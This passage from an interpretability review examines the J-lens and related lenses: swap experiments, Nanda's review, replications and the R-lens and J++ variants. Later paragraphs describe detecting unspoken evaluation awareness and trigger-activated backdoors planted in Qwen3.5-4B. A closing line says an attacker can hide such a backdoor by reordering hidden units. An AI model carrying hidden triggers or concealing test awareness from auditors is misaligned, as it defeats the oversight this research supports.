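These swaps might have worked only because the directions overlap. For example, if the direction for "spider" contained some of the direction for "8", the swap would change the answer directly. Swapping the answers themselves should then work at the same depth as swapping the intermediate steps. In Sonnet 4.5, however, swaps of the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model computes the intermediate step first and then uses it to compute the answer.

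Another experiment applied the same swap to different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

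The J-lens covers only part of what a model uses. The J-lens directions active at one time account for at most 10% of the variation in a layer's activations. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, and asked it about a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A swap can therefore leave a behaviour unchanged even though the behaviour depends on the same information stored elsewhere.

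### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked Nanda to review the paper and published his comments with those of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026). In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda finds the swaps of intermediate steps the most convincing evidence that models store these steps in a form that many later computations can use. He thinks the J-lens approximates that store and doubts that there is one concept for each token.

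Nanda also explains why a Jacobian works better here than a regression. The tuned lens, an earlier method, learns a linear map for each layer that predicts the model's final output from the layer's activations. This map captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including conclusions the model has not yet computed. Gurnee and colleagues also observed this and found that the tuned lens often showed the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

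A simplified case shows how this happens. Let s be 1 where a text concerns a spider, at 1% of positions, and 0 elsewhere. At a later layer, attention brings in g, which is 1 if the text has asked about legs and 0 otherwise. A unit for "eight" then computes 2 · ReLU(s + g − 1.5), which is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose half of the spider positions come with a question about legs, and no other positions do. The "eight" unit averages 0.5 when s is 1 and 0 when s is 0, so a regression on s has a slope of 0.5. The unit's gradient with respect to s is 2 at the 0.5% of positions where the unit is active and 0 elsewhere, so it averages 0.01. The link between the spider activation and "eight" is therefore 50 times weaker in the averaged Jacobian than in the regression.

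A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, which was a weakness when people wanted to know the effect of large ones. This limitation helps here, because a tiny increase in "spider" is usually too small to trigger the later steps that convert "spider" into a number.

Nanda still expects the lens to miss concepts that no single token expresses. He also expects averaging over general text to give imprecise directions, even for concepts that a token does express. He thinks this imprecision will do more harm when intervening on activations than when reading them, because removing an imprecise direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding one also adds whatever else the direction contains. He therefore recommends the lens for suggesting hypotheses and considers it less useful for confirming them.

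Nanda's team reproduced several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts of 128 tokens. They noticed that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" tended to appear on ambiguous sentences, and that suppressing the corresponding directions made the model worse at working out the context. Nanda calls this preliminary. On some of the prompts he examined, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, so Anthropic's check against the simpler explanation gave a less clear result on some Qwen prompts. He also points out that most of the measured advantage over the logit lens came from including later positions in the average, and that a version restricted to the current position was only slightly better.

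### Tests on other models

The J-lens improves on the logit lens in some models but not others. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for unspoken intermediate steps in language-model agents that had received other agents' answers. In two Qwen models, the J-lens found the steps many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma, both lenses found them only near the output. Results for Llama were mixed. When the other agents agreed with it, the step scored 0.52 with the J-lens and 0.07 with the logit lens, but when it had given in to them, neither lens found much before the last layers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that the J-lens detected more suppressed answers than the logit lens at every depth of Minerva-7B, although the paper's intervention tests used only 25 prompts.

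The clearest negative result is a failed replication on GPT-2, reported in *J-Lens*, a post by a self-described beginner. The main test was whether each lens could recover the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This test suits the logit lens, but the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The code passed two sensible checks, including one that turned the J-lens into the logit lens, and refitting with 150 text sequences instead of 30 did not help. The result is weak evidence about current models, because GPT-2 is an old model on which the logit lens is known to work well, and the larger version tested has only 355 million parameters. It is still a good reason to compare the two lenses on any new model before relying on the J-lens.

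The choice of text for the average seems to matter less. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) built a score from J-lens readouts and refitted the lens on different collections of text. The resulting rankings correlated at 0.964 to 0.990.

The J-lens's results can depend heavily on which words are looked for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker when it recognised a test, and checked whether the J-lens could predict the marker from activations at the start of the answer. Anthropic's readout had a median AUROC of 0.531 across four benchmarks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A longer list of words raised it to 0.717. An auditor who looked for the wrong words could conclude that the model had not recognised the test.

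### Noisy gradients and two repairs

The J-lens works best in the middle of a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at roughly 38 to 92% of its depth. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing that words can express or because the lens fails to detect what they contain.

The lens may be unreliable because it averages gradients, which can vary sharply from one input to the next, and a few extreme values can dominate the average. If the gradient of the right word's score with respect to an activation is 1 at 999 positions and −2,000 at one, the average is about −1, and the lens ranks the word lower. Gradients from early layers also pass through more normalisations and non-linear functions, each of which can add to the error.

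*R-lens* tests this suspicion by changing the backward pass. It applies rules from layer-wise relevance propagation to the normalisation layers and MLP blocks, leaves the attention layers unchanged and averages the results as before. For a prompt about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens found "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens found it only at layer 14. On the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, but the J-lens never found the word at that position.

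The R-lens might produce clearer words without finding concepts that the model uses, so the researchers also removed the direction for the intermediate step while models answered 30 questions. On nearly all the models, accuracy fell much further with directions from the R-lens than with those from the J-lens or the logit lens. Some early layers therefore contain usable concepts that the J-lens misses. In readouts, the R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models and its largest advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Most concepts appear again in later layers, where the J-lens also finds them, so the R-lens mainly helps to follow a computation from layer to layer.

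The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in October 2026, uses the same backward rules and also deals with the average itself. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe the procedure. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters of similar ones, averages the Jacobian within each cluster and combines the eight results:

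J++_ℓ = w_1 · J_1 + w_2 · J_2 + … + w_8 · J_8

The procedure chooses the weights w, which can be negative, so that the lens finds the known intermediate step in a set of practice questions, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters with poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, so reading an activation takes no more computation than before.

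Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the J++ lens finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. But the J++ lens's weights come from questions with known intermediate steps, so a different kind of task is a fairer test. Petrowitsch and colleagues used such a task. They trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B to have backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They then tried to identify each behaviour by comparing the model's weights before and after training. This comparison gives directions in the residual stream, which a lens can turn into words.

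The J++ lens ranked words that named the backdoor higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and in 11 it put one of them in the top ten. The plain J-lens improved the median ranking across layers in 10 settings but rarely improved the combined ranking, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers. When the researchers compared activations instead of weights, both lenses helped with some backdoors and not with others. They also found that an attacker could hide a backdoor from the weight comparison by reordering the model's hidden units, which doesn't change its outputs.
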